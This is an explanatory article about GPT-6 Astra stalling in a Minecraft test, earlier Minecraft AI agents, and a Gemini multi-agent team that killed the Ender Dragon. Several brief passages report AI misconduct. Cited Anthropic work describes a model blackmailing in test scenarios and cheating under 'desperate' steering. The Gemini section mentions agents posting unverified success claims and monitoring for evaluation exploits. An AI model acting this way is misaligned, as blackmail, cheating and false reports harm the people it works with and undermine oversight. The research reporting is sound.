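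Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* that compaction can cause something similar. They gave MiniMax-M3 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and used the same model to write the summaries. At the last decision of each task, where the agent should finish, they sampled ten possible next actions with different versions of the history. The agent finished in 66.6% of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6% with a summary under the tightest memory limit. When the harness discarded the oldest material and kept the newest word for word, the agent finished in 77.2%. An agent that doesn't notice it has finished a job may well keep working on it, for example by planting more potatoes when it already has plenty.

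Min and colleagues also measured how far the agent's choice of next action drifted from the choice it would have made with the full history. On a scale where 0 means no drift, the score was 0.149 when recent events stayed in the context verbatim, 0.233 when a summary replaced them and 0.289 when the researchers left them out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the influence that recent events had when kept verbatim. In another test, the researchers restored the same situation with the context from before and after each of 590 compactions, then let the agent take up to five actions. After compaction, it took more actions that the apps rejected and repeated more of its earlier calls.

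The damage is greater when the summary fails. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a setup error that made 98.3% of full summaries fail and left agents with a short fragment of their history. The agents redid finished work, and the average task went from 22 turns to 30. Neither study used Astra, and the limits in the AppWorld tests were only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

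#### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores add

ARC Prize's test of Astra with two harnesses is direct evidence that the model depends on its memory system. The test used ARC-AGI-3 games, which are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The weaker harness gave Astra everything it needed to solve a game but carried over only Astra's visible notes. The stronger one also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and compacted the conversation when it got long.

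| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Hidden reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Apart from an unusual result with no reasoning effort, more thinking partly made up for the missing memory. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, preserving its reasoning also cut token use by 49% and made the runs 3.66 times faster.

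ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as a dense shorthand, almost like code, for tracking objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. Astra still couldn't fit everything it needed into them. It kept notes in Minecraft too, but it isn't known whether Vals also preserved its hidden reasoning.

These results are a poor guide to what happened with the potatoes in Minecraft in other respects. The better harness used compaction, so compaction isn't always harmful. The harnesses differ in how they handle hidden reasoning and in how much of the conversation they keep, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Unlike Minecraft, the games wait for the player and don't involve chance. Above all, Astra had to discover the goal in each game, whereas Vals gave it one in Minecraft. A low score can mean that Astra forgot how a mechanism worked rather than what it was trying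 to do.

#### Memory in Minecraft itself

The Minecraft experiments by Su and colleagues come closer, because they changed only the memory system and kept the model, prompts and controls the same. Astra reached 16 milestones with the full system, in which the agent regularly reviews its experience and updates its knowledge and plans. The average dropped to 9.0 without this review step, and to 9.3 when a plain log replaced the searchable index.

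Both are below the 11.0 and 12.7 that Astra reached with the simpler systems. This is strange because the simpler systems lack those parts too. With three runs per version, the difference could be partly luck. It's also possible that an agent does worse with a complex memory system that has parts missing than with a complete simple one.

But these agents could hardly have forgotten the dragon. On every turn, the harness showed them the list of milestones, the first one they hadn't reached, and the number of turns since anything had last changed. So the differences in score must come mostly from remembering places, methods and past mistakes.

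Losing track of places might be enough to explain why Astra stopped pursuing its goal. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues gave new agents varying amounts of an earlier agent's memory and asked them to find iron, diamond or gold in the same world. The agents succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with none. If Astra's notes no longer contained the location of its portal, it could have known that it was supposed to kill a dragon without knowing where to go.

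#### Warnings in capital letters

The chest warning in Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* is too short to displace anything from a million-token window, but it might displace other information from a summary of a few hundred words, especially if Astra kept copying it into later summaries. An agent that rereads several urgent warnings and one calm mention of the dragon may well give the warnings more weight, although none of these studies tested that.

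*MineEvolve* (2026) is a system that helps Minecraft agents learn from failure. After repeated failures, it writes a "remedy" that records when the problem occurs, what went wrong and which action would repair it. It rejects vague advice such as "be more careful". With GPT-5.5 as the planner, its success rate on the harder tasks was 40.2%, against 35.7% for the best competing system. By this standard, Astra's chest note is decent because it names a mistake and a way to avoid it, but it doesn't help Astra recover. None of the notes Vals published contains a next step, such as going back to the blaze farm, but Vals published only a few.

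The biggest problem for the memory explanation is that Vals's harness may well have repeated the instruction to kill the dragon after every compaction, as a well-designed harness would. OpenAI also says that Astra is better than earlier models at taking on new requests without dropping the broader task, though this is a company's claim about its own product and mainly concerns users who change their instructions partway through. Astra scored 96.3% in recall tests on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, so it is unlikely to have simply overlooked a goal that was still in its context.

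### Agents that broke down before Astra

Other long-running agents have also gone off course, some using more dramatic language than Astra did. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. A run could use more than 20 million tokens. The agent saw only about 30,000 at a time, but it could save information in a notepad and a searchable database.

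Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs in which it broke down. In one, Sonnet wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. It failed to restock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's context window filled up and when it broke down, which counts against the simplest memory explanation, that agents fail because they run out of context. Sonnet's failure began with a false belief, and its later actions followed fairly logically from it.

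Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a different kind of episode. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a livestream, with a harness that added data from the game to the screenshots. When its Pokémon were badly hurt, the model repeatedly reasoned about needing to heal them or escape. Viewers learned to recognise this pattern, which Google called simulated "panic". Google observed that the model reasoned worse while it lasted and sometimes stopped using a pathfinding tool it had relied on before.

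The same report describes how false statements about the game got into the agent's goals and summaries and could take a very long time to remove. Once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google didn't test how much the bad summaries, the repetition and the emotional-sounding text each contributed to the bad play. Gemini did finish the game, in 813 hours the first time and about half that the second.

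Newer models do much better. On Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year. Astra itself finished Portal in the run that Notebookcheck covered. Portal is an easier game to stay focused on than Minecraft, because each room has an exit and a player who dies loses only a minute or two, while a Minecraft player farming potatoes sees nothing that leads toward the dragon. The Gemini 4 team in the study by Faldor and colleagues is a closer comparison, because its agents also lost items and went on to win. Not every current agent, therefore, reacts to a setback as Astra did, by farming potatoes.

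### Astra may have acted like a human player

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints about Creepers. After the explosion, Astra's situation matched a familiar story in which a player loses everything, swears never to trust a chest again, and either quits or does small tasks at home for a while. A model trained to continue text might continue this story too. On this reading, Astra wrote "ever again" and used capital letters because players telling this story write that way, and it farmed because the story often continues with quiet work at home.

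Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) show in *Gemma Needs Help* that part of this is plausible. They gave nine models puzzles and questions, many of them impossible, and rejected the answers over three to eight turns. Another model rated the frustration expressed in 4,000 responses from each model on a scale of 0 to 10. In the eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of runs with Google's Gemma 27B reached 5 or higher, a level that includes lines like "Why is my brain struggling?" Gemini models also showed distress, while the rate for all the others was below 1%.

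To find out where this comes from, Soligo and colleagues compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with their base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model the beginning of a frustrated answer and let it continue. The base models continued in broadly similar ways, as one would expect if they had all picked up the habit from human writing. Assistant training then increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

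This means imitation depends on how a company trains its model, and the evidence on OpenAI's models suggests they are not prone to it. Even GPT-5.2's most frustrated answers were almost entirely technical. Astra is a later model and could be different, but most of its published notes are also technical, with orders, corrections and some shouting. The tests lasted at most eight turns and measured what the models wrote, which may have little to do with how they would play a game for days.

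The imitation explanation is also weak because it could explain almost anything Astra did. Some players who lose everything go straight back to the Nether in a rage, and if Astra had done that, it would also have counted as imitation. The most specific version is that the scene looked like the first day of a new game, with no bed and few possessions, so Astra followed the usual advice for beginners and secured some food. But then it should have gone on to make tools and armour, as beginner's guides also advise.

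### An internal state resembling discouragement

Whether something inside Astra worked like discouragement is a separate question from whether Astra felt anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind of question in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its internal activity while it processed the stories, and averaged that activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average. This left a pattern specific to that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

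These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern gets stronger as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. The patterns also affect behaviour, which the researchers test by artificially strengthening one, a method they call steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs of a test scenario. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. During impossible programming tasks, the "desperate" pattern grew with each failed attempt and peaked when Claude considered cheating.

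The finding most relevant to the potatoes is that steering changed which activities Claude preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. If Astra works in a similar way, the explosion could have given it a negative association with another expedition, so that it chose the potato field turn after turn.

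However, a state like this would have to last for hours, and the patterns in Claude don't last that long by themselves. They follow the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting mood in the model's ongoing activity. The model can still pick up an earlier emotion by looking back at earlier text. Astra's notes could have had this effect, because each reading of the warning about the chest would have reminded it of the loss. The explanation therefore also depends on memory, since different notes would have let the mood fade.

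The notes are weak evidence of such a state. The line about sugar cane looks more like a corrected visual error. The agents that Su and colleagues studied made similar corrections when there had been no explosion. One noted a pale animal that it expected to be a sheep, then enlarged the image and found a wolf. Later it had to check whether a pink shape was a pig or a dyed sheep. But calm notes wouldn't rule out an internal state. When Anthropic steered Claude towards "desperate", Claude sometimes cheated more while its reasoning read as composed and methodical.

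None of this research was on Astra. OpenAI trained Astra separately, so it may not have the same patterns or use them in the same way. The strongest effects in Claude were on cheating and blackmail. In those tests, desperation made the model try harder to reach its goal by bad means, which is nearly the opposite of giving up. Anthropic also stresses that its findings don't show whether a model feels anything. Discouragement is possible in Astra, but it has the least evidence of the four explanations.

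### How to tell the explanations apart

Vals could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing records it already has. The most useful would be the prompt, every summary and note with its time, and Astra's inventory throughout the farming. A steadily growing number of potatoes, along with a written target, would support the restart explanation. If the summaries stopped mentioning the dragon, that would support the memory failure explanation. The records might not contain Astra's reasons, since even ARC Prize couldn't read the hidden reasoning that its harness preserved.

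Repeat runs would be better because Vals could change one thing at a time. Minecraft stores its worlds as files, so if Vals kept a copy from just after the explosion, it could restart Astra from there with the same notes. Otherwise, it could build a similar camp and recreate the explosion.

| Explanation | What the full notes should contain | What should end the farming |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible restart | A target for food and a plan for afterwards | Giving Astra plenty of food |
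| Memory failure | Less about the dragon or the portal after each compaction | Showing Astra the goal and the portal's location every turn |
| Imitation of players | Phrases typical of players' stories, with actions to match | Rewriting the same notes in neutral language |
| State resembling discouragement | Possibly nothing unusual | Steering Astra's internal activity towards calm |

Some of these changes would help for more than one reason. Neutral notes might keep Astra from imitating a story, but they might also avoid reviving a negative state. Only steering would separate those two explanations, and it requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI has and Vals doesn't. Vals could add a version with no explosion, in which Astra starts with a field and few supplies. If Astra farmed for hours there too, the loss of the chest would have had little to do with its farming in the original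 test.

Ten runs of each version would be enough to detect a large effect. Suppose Astra kept farming in eight of ten ordinary runs but in only two of ten with a reminder of the goal. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. If there were only five runs of each, and Astra kept farming in four ordinary runs and one with the reminder, the chance would be 21%. At the $24 an hour estimated from the Portal run, ten five-hour runs would cost about $1,200, so Vals could test the unchanged notes, the reminder, the neutral wording and the version without an explosion for about $4,800.

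## Whether any AI had got further in Minecraft before

Vals wrote on X that Astra "had gotten further than any AI system had ever gone in Minecraft", according to Beebom. Taken literally, this is wrong, because an AI entertainer called Neuro-sama had completed the game nine months earlier with a lot of human help, and a bot that follows hand-written rules had finished it alone in 2021. The claim is probably right if it is limited to AI systems that play alone from the screen.

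### Which systems Vals had in mind

Several news reports narrowed the claim, perhaps unintentionally. Petryszyn writes that Astra made more progress than any AI previously tested in this way, and Infobae that it got further than any other AI system tested so far. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE at one point compares Astra only with systems that Vals had tested. Tom's Hardware writes in one sentence that Astra got further than any AI system had in Vals's 141-hour test, and in another that it got further than any had ever gone in Minecraft.

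Narrow versions of the claim, such as "further than any system Vals tested", are hard to check. Tom's Hardware writes that Astra "outclassed rivals" but names none, and Vals doesn't seem to have published a Minecraft result for any other model. Vals may have tried a few before choosing Astra for the stream, but it probably didn't run many of them for 141 hours, because each run of that length could easily cost thousands of dollars. So the claim could mean that Astra beat several strong competitors, or just one older model that played for a few hours.

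"Further" also has no clear meaning in a game without levels. One agent could collect more kinds of items than another without getting any closer to killing the dragon. Since Vals gave Astra the goal of killing the dragon, the fairest measure is probably how many of the steps needed to kill it each system completed.

### Why researchers usually aimed for a diamond

For most of the history of AI in Minecraft, researchers wanted an agent that could find a diamond, not one that could kill the dragon. The MineRL competition, which began in 2019, made finding a diamond a standard challenge. Entrants got a dataset of more than 60 million frames of human play and had four days to train an agent on one computer. No agent found a diamond in the first year.

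A diamond is a convenient target. An agent has to complete a chain of steps in roughly the right order, so it can't succeed by luck alone. Researchers can reward each step and check the agent's inventory to see whether it has succeeded. The agent also never has to leave the Overworld or win a difficult fight.

The task is also short. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American. Minecraft updates 20 times a second, so an agent that acts at every update would need 24,000 to 36,000 actions at that pace. The 45 hours that a typical player needs to finish the game contain about 3.2 million. (An expert would need far fewer, but so far the agents haven't played like experts.)

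This difference matters a lot for reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of these agents. The agent tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the only reward is for killing the dragon, an untrained agent will never earn it and so can't learn from it. Researchers can add rewards for collecting blaze rods and pearls, but the agent still has to survive long enough to earn the first of those rewards.

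*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks for AI agents. Most are much smaller than killing the dragon, such as shearing a sheep or building something from a description. Killing the dragon had its own category, "Playthrough", and the researchers described it as a moonshot. They also collected about 730,000 YouTube videos, along with wiki pages and Reddit posts, hoping that agents could learn from what players had worked out. The agents they trained attempted only short tasks.

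Three years later, when Scientific American covered an agent that could find diamonds, the computer scientist Jeff Clune called killing the dragon an even bigger target. Clune had worked on one of the earlier diamond projects.

### From human videos to diamond tools

Clune's project was VPT, which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Video PreTraining* (2022). YouTube has a huge amount of Minecraft footage, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen and the controls. They used these recordings to train a model that works out the key presses from the video. This is easier than playing, because the model can use the video from after each press as well as before it.

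They then had the model label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on the labelled video to predict a player's next action from past frames only. The resulting agent could chop trees and craft simple items using ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. They improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The finished agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent that started reinforcement learning without the video training made almost no progress.

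VPT is an important comparison for Vals's claim because it had the same kind of controls as Astra, and even had to drag items around the crafting menu with the mouse. But Astra went well past the diamond pickaxe on the route to the dragon, with no known training specifically for Minecraft.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) took nearly the opposite approach, using GPT-4, a general language model, without training it further. GPT-4 received a text description of its surroundings and chose a task that suited its current equipment. It then wrote a program for the task and ran it through Mineflayer. If something went wrong, it read the error messages and tried again. Once a separate GPT-4 check confirmed that the task was complete, Voyager saved the program in a library for later use.

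Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of this process and made a diamond tool in one of three runs, though it didn't have to play from the screen. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system in which a language model chose from a set of ready-made actions. The system found a diamond in 67.5% of attempts and, over many runs, obtained all 262 items on the researchers' list for the Overworld. It very probably obtained more kinds of item than Astra, though the list excludes the blaze rods Astra collected, which come from the Nether.

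### Agents that learned inside a model of the game

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds without human examples. As it plays, it learns to predict what will happen after each action. It then practises on sequences of events it has predicted, which is much faster than trying everything in the game. In each game, the researchers rewarded it the first time it reached each of 12 steps, the last of which was getting a diamond.

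DreamerV3 took around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, Hafner told Scientific American. The researchers started a new game every 30 minutes, or more than 400 games in total, so that the agent would learn general rules rather than the layout of one world. Nine days is longer than Vals's 141-hour test, but DreamerV3 started with no knowledge of Minecraft, whereas Astra had presumably been trained on thousands of pages about it.

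DreamerV3 also had easier controls than VPT. It received a small image of the screen along with its inventory and health as numbers, and could craft an item with a single action. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent still trying random actions rarely holds down a button long enough to mine anything. These choices are sensible for studying learning, but they mean that getting a diamond with DreamerV3 isn't quite the same achievement as getting one with VPT.

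Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed most of that help in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which introduced an agent called Dreamer 4. It used the mouse and keyboard, and learned to predict the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded play that OpenAI had released with VPT. It then practised inside its own predictions, never in Minecraft itself. When tested in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%.

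SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2025, is more like Astra. It is built around Gemini, a general-purpose model, and plays many different 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing other games and used the MineDojo version of Minecraft to test how well its skills carried over to a game it hadn't trained on. Those tests consisted of separate short instructions, so they don't show how far SIMA 2 would get toward the dragon if left to play for six days.

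| System | How it controlled the game | Length of one attempt | Furthest reported point on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Screen, keyboard and mouse | 10 minutes | Diamond pickaxe |
| Voyager | Programming access | 160 rounds of prompting | Diamond tool |
| DreamerV3 | Small image and status numbers, simplified actions | 30 minutes | Diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen, keyboard and mouse | 60 minutes | Diamond |
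| SIMA 2 | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Short tasks | Didn't attempt the route |
| Astra in Vals's run | Screen, keyboard and mouse | 141 hours | Blaze rods and ender pearls |

Astra clearly got further than the others in this table, although it may have skipped diamonds, which researchers had spent years trying to get AIs to collect. That doesn't count against its progress toward the dragon, but it means Vals's run can't be ranked on the older measure of collecting diamonds.

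Astra also had far more time. Its run was 141 times as long as a Dreamer 4 game and 846 times as long as a VPT game. Those shorter games don't show whether either agent could have reached the Nether with more time, though more time probably wouldn't have helped VPT much. VPT could look back directly over only about six seconds of play, so it had no good way to remember where it had left a portal an hour earlier, whereas Astra could write the location down.

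### A scripted bot had already finished the game

Unlike these research systems, a hobbyist's bot called AltoClef comes close to refuting Vals's claim, if it counts as an AI system. The open-source program splits a goal into smaller tasks, such as finding food, making armour and mining ore, and works through them using rules that its programmers wrote. According to its project page, on May 24, 2021, it became the first bot to finish Minecraft entirely by itself.

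AltoClef contains no language model, doesn't learn, and reads the game's state directly. Most people who talk about AI in 2026 wouldn't count it as AI, and Vals presumably didn't mean to. But players have called the scripted opponents in video games "AI" for decades, so it isn't obvious that AltoClef should be excluded.

AltoClef also shows that killing the dragon isn't hard for every kind of program. A person who knows the route can write most of the plan in advance, and a program with exact coordinates can follow it. So a claim about progress in Minecraft doesn't mean much unless we know who made the plan and what the player could see. Astra seems to have made its own plan and seen only the screen, which makes its three pearls more interesting than their number suggests.

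### Neuro-sama's Hardcore run

Neuro-sama is a better counterexample because it is clearly an AI system. It is a VTuber, an online entertainer who appears as an animated character, but a large language model generates what it says. A British programmer who goes by Vedal created it and streams it on Twitch. It began as a bot for a rhythm game and was playing Minecraft on stream soon after its debut as a talking character in December 2022.

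In December 2025, Neuro-sama tried to finish Minecraft in Hardcore mode with Vedal and two human streamers, Filian and Crelly. This mode locks the difficulty at Hard, and players who die can't respawn. The group succeeded on their 87th run, according to GameSpot's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* (December 9, 2025). In a seven-hour stream, Neuro-sama went to the Nether, found a stronghold and entered the portal to face the dragon.

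This goes beyond anything Astra did in Vals's run, and it happened a little over nine months before Vals posted its claim.

#### How much the humans did

Neuro-sama may have contributed fairly little to the achievement. Crelly, whom GameSpot calls its "unofficial new babysitter", spent most of the late game distracting Neuro-sama and keeping it alive. Neuro-sama had struggled to survive in earlier attempts, when it would dig straight down for no clear reason or drown in the middle of a lake.

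During the successful run, Neuro-sama wandered the Overworld with Crelly, building houses, picking flowers for Vedal and playing tag. None of this helps a player reach the dragon, so other players may well have collected most of the materials for the Eyes of Ender, which the group needed to find the stronghold and open the portal. It's unclear who landed the final blow, or whether Neuro-sama damaged the dragon at all.

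The group also put a carved pumpkin on Neuro-sama's head. Endermen don't attack a player who looks at them while wearing one, which removes one of the main dangers of the late game. The pumpkin blocks most of the player's view.

The time it took is further evidence of this. Seven hours is less than a sixth of what a typical human needs to finish the game. That is quite ordinary for a group in which some players already know the route, but it would be remarkable for an agent that digs holes at random.

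According to the headline, some people weren't happy with the result. The obvious objection is that Neuro-sama had help. If human players can gather the items, find the portal and guard the AI on the way, then even a program that only follows the nearest player could "complete" Minecraft. But nobody hid the help. The run was a group stream for entertainment, and much of the fun was watching three people try to keep an accident-prone companion alive. GameSpot's later article *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Just Obliterated Her Own Massive Twitch World Record* (2025) describes Neuro-sama as completing the run "with her creator and friends", which is about right.

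Neuro-sama had 86 failed runs before the successful one, a success rate of about 1% even with humans helping, while Vals reported a single run with Astra. But Neuro-sama played under much harsher rules. Any death could end the game for good, whereas Astra could respawn and probably kept its items. If Vals had used Hardcore mode, Astra's first death would have ended the run, possibly long before the potatoes.

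#### How Neuro-sama controlled its character

Neuro-sama's run is also hard to compare with Astra's because it's unclear how Vedal connected Neuro-sama to Minecraft. Vedal has released a toolkit for connecting other games, which sends Neuro-sama a text description of what is happening and lets it choose from actions that the game's developer has defined. If the Minecraft stream used something similar, separate software handled the walking and fighting, and Neuro-sama mainly chose what to do next.

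GameSpot writes, with its own quotation marks, that Neuro-sama can "see" games and respond to them. The pumpkin covered most of the screen, which hints that Neuro-sama didn't rely on the picture to move. This is weak evidence, because an agent that did rely on it could perhaps have managed with a human guard.

Neuro-sama was well known on Twitch, where Vals streamed Astra's run. About two weeks after the Hardcore run, Neuro-sama's channel broke its own record for the largest "hype train", a Twitch event that measures a burst of viewer support, with 118,989 subscriptions in a few hours. Vals probably knew about Neuro-sama, or could have found out quickly, and either didn't think of it or didn't count a group effort.

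### Which version of the record holds up

The claim that no AI system had ever got as far in Minecraft is literally false, because Neuro-sama had. The claim could be defended by reading "gotten further" as getting there without help. That is a reasonable requirement for a record, but then Vals should have written that Astra was playing alone.

Adding "alone" to the claim rules out Neuro-sama but not AltoClef. Excluding programs that follow hand-written rules removes AltoClef too, and leaves a claim about learned AI systems that play by themselves. That claim is probably true for the period before September 2026. None of the research systems described here had collected both blaze rods and ender pearls in a normal game, as far as their developers reported. The claim is less certain for hobby projects. Mineflayer is free and many people have connected language models to it, so someone may have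 got to the Nether and back without writing a paper about it.

The claim is safest when it also specifies the controls: Astra had probably got further toward the Ender Dragon than any earlier AI system playing alone from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The comparison doesn't need to be limited to general-purpose systems, because VPT and Dreamer 4, which were trained specifically for Minecraft and also played from the screen, both stopped at diamonds. Astra's result is more impressive because it is general-purpose.

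Even this version of the claim relies on Vals's account of its own test. It would be weaker if Astra had tools or human help that Vals hasn't mentioned.

The record was also short-lived if one ignores the controls. A Claude Opus 5 agent's dragon kill is dated September 15, the same day as Vals's post.

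## AI agents that killed the Ender Dragon in September and October 2026

Three AI projects that killed the Ender Dragon became public around the time of Vals's post or in the month after. One used Claude Opus 5, another used Astra as a planner, and the third, from Google DeepMind, put four Gemini 4 Argon agents in a shared world. Unlike Astra in Vals's test, none of them played from the screen with a keyboard and mouse.

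### Four agents and a one-paragraph objective

Google DeepMind's run is by far the best documented. Faldor and colleagues placed four agents in a new, randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled. The agents were copies of a general-purpose coding agent, each with its own cloud machine. Their characters were named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame.

The researchers gave the agents one paragraph of instructions about the game. Defeating the dragon was the only criterion for success, and the agents could do anything within the rules of survival mode and decide for themselves how to divide the work. The other instructions were those these agents get in any environment, such as to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and report honestly.

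The agents played by writing programs for Mineflayer. They could talk in the game's chat, but an agent saw a message only with the output of its next program, so a warning about a monster could easily arrive too late. Each agent also had a memory for information that had to last, with a private part and a part that the whole team could read.

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. It checked the players' claims against the server's records and looked for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. It found none, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs.

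The agents also had a web search tool, which could have given them a complete strategy. Faldor and colleagues point out that none of the programs made a network request and that no web source is mentioned in the chat. This doesn't quite rule out a search, because an agent would normally search with its own tool rather than through a program running in the game. The slow fight with the dragon is better evidence that the agents didn't look up a strategy, since they took hours to work out something they could have read in a guide.

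### From the first tools to the Eyes of Ender

| Time into the run | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 h 06 min | Stone tools |
| 0 h 14 min | Iron tools and a bucket |
| 1 h 04 min | Flint and steel |
| 1 h 42 min | Nether portal |
| 2 h 57 min | Nether fortress |
| 3 h 06 min | Ender pearls |
| 4 h 17 min | Blaze rods |
| 10 h 43 min | Eyes of Ender |
| 13 h 17 min | Stronghold, with the End portal open |
| 13 h 33 min | Arrival in the End |
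| 26 h 34 min | Last of the ten crystals destroyed |
| 27 h 14 min | Dragon dead |

The Gemini team had both rods and pearls after a little over four hours, or about 17 hours of play added up across its four characters. Astra's progress in Vals's run peaked at about the same point, after more than a hundred hours according to IT之家.

Ten minutes in, janesick proposed in chat who should do what, and auratian replied with a different plan within a minute. Soon gyldenia was looking for food, beds and flint, bulicame was digging for diamonds, janesick was smelting iron and making tools, and auratian was preparing the portal. Auratian had found 55 blocks of lava in a village, so the team didn't have to search for any.

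To get ender pearls, three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high in a warped forest, the same type of biome where Astra got its three pearls. An Enderman is nearly three blocks tall, so when a player inside the shelter looks at one, it teleports over but can't get in. After five and a half hours, the team had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

Blaze powder was harder to keep, and getting it back to the Overworld took more than six hours. During that time, janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, which is what six blaze rods yield and equivalent to what Astra lost with its chest. One second after dying, janesick reported in chat that it was coming back with the powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. A program may well have posted a prewritten message. That had happened when auratian announced a success that hadn't occurred.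 Two minutes later, auratian retracted the claim and blamed a part of its script that posted the message without a check.

After a Ghast's fireball destroyed the pile of dropped items, auratian posted a rule for everyone, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. These posts are more useful than the warnings Vals published from Astra's run.

Some of the fixes were code. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a helper function that works around it appears in 655 programs by all four agents. Programs also repeatedly ran out of time and left some of their code running. The agents wrote a counter that makes this leftover code stop itself, and more than half of their programs refer to it. Human players don't need a tool like that, so some of the 27 hours went into problems with the controls rather than with Minecraft.

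### Finding the stronghold from two throws

Once the team had Eyes of Ender, janesick located the stronghold by throwing two of them from different places and calculating where their lines of flight crossed.

To get the direction of a throw, janesick's program recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds, or about once per game update, for up to four and a half seconds. It stored each position to four decimal places, far more precisely than a person can judge it from the screen.

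The rest is school geometry. Minecraft gives a position on the map by two coordinates, *x* (east) and *z* (south). Suppose the first throw is from (*x*₁, *z*₁) and the eye flies in the direction (*u*₁, *v*₁), where the direction has length one. A point *t*₁ blocks along that line is at

(*x*₁ + *t*₁*u*₁, *z*₁ + *t*₁*v*₁).

The second throw gives a line of the same form, with a 2 in place of each 1. Where the lines cross, both coordinates must match:

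*x*₁ + *t*₁*u*₁ = *x*₂ + *t*₂*u*₂
*z*₁ + *t*₁*v*₁ = *z*₂ + *t*₂*v*₂

These are two equations with two unknowns, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Eliminating *t*₂ gives

*t*₁ = [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)*v*₂ − (*z*₂ − *z*₁)*u*₂] / (*u*₁*v*₂ − *v*₁*u*₂).

If the lines are parallel, they don't cross and the denominator is zero, so the program checked for that before dividing.

The first throw was from (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461), a little east of north. The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks along it, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from there.

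That is a good result, because a small error in direction causes a large error in position at this distance. If the second throw is *b* blocks to the side of the first and the stronghold is *D* blocks away, an error of *δ* radians in one of the two directions shifts the point where the lines cross by about *D*²*δ*/*b*. With *D* = 1,280 and *b* = 200, an error of one degree shifts it by about 140 blocks. Some of the 43 blocks may not be measuring error, because an eye leads players to the stronghold but not necessarily to its portal room.

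Then the team had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres from the village. When auratian drowned eight blocks from bulicame, it was carrying all twelve, and the eyes fell into the water, where they would vanish after the usual five minutes. Both janesick and auratian sent bulicame the exact spot and the minute when the eyes would vanish, and bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

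Giving everything to one character was much the same mistake as putting everything in one chest. The team recovered from it because another player was a few steps away and the agents knew the coordinates and the deadline. Astra was playing alone and had nobody at its camp to collect its rods and pearls.

### Nearly fourteen hours in the End

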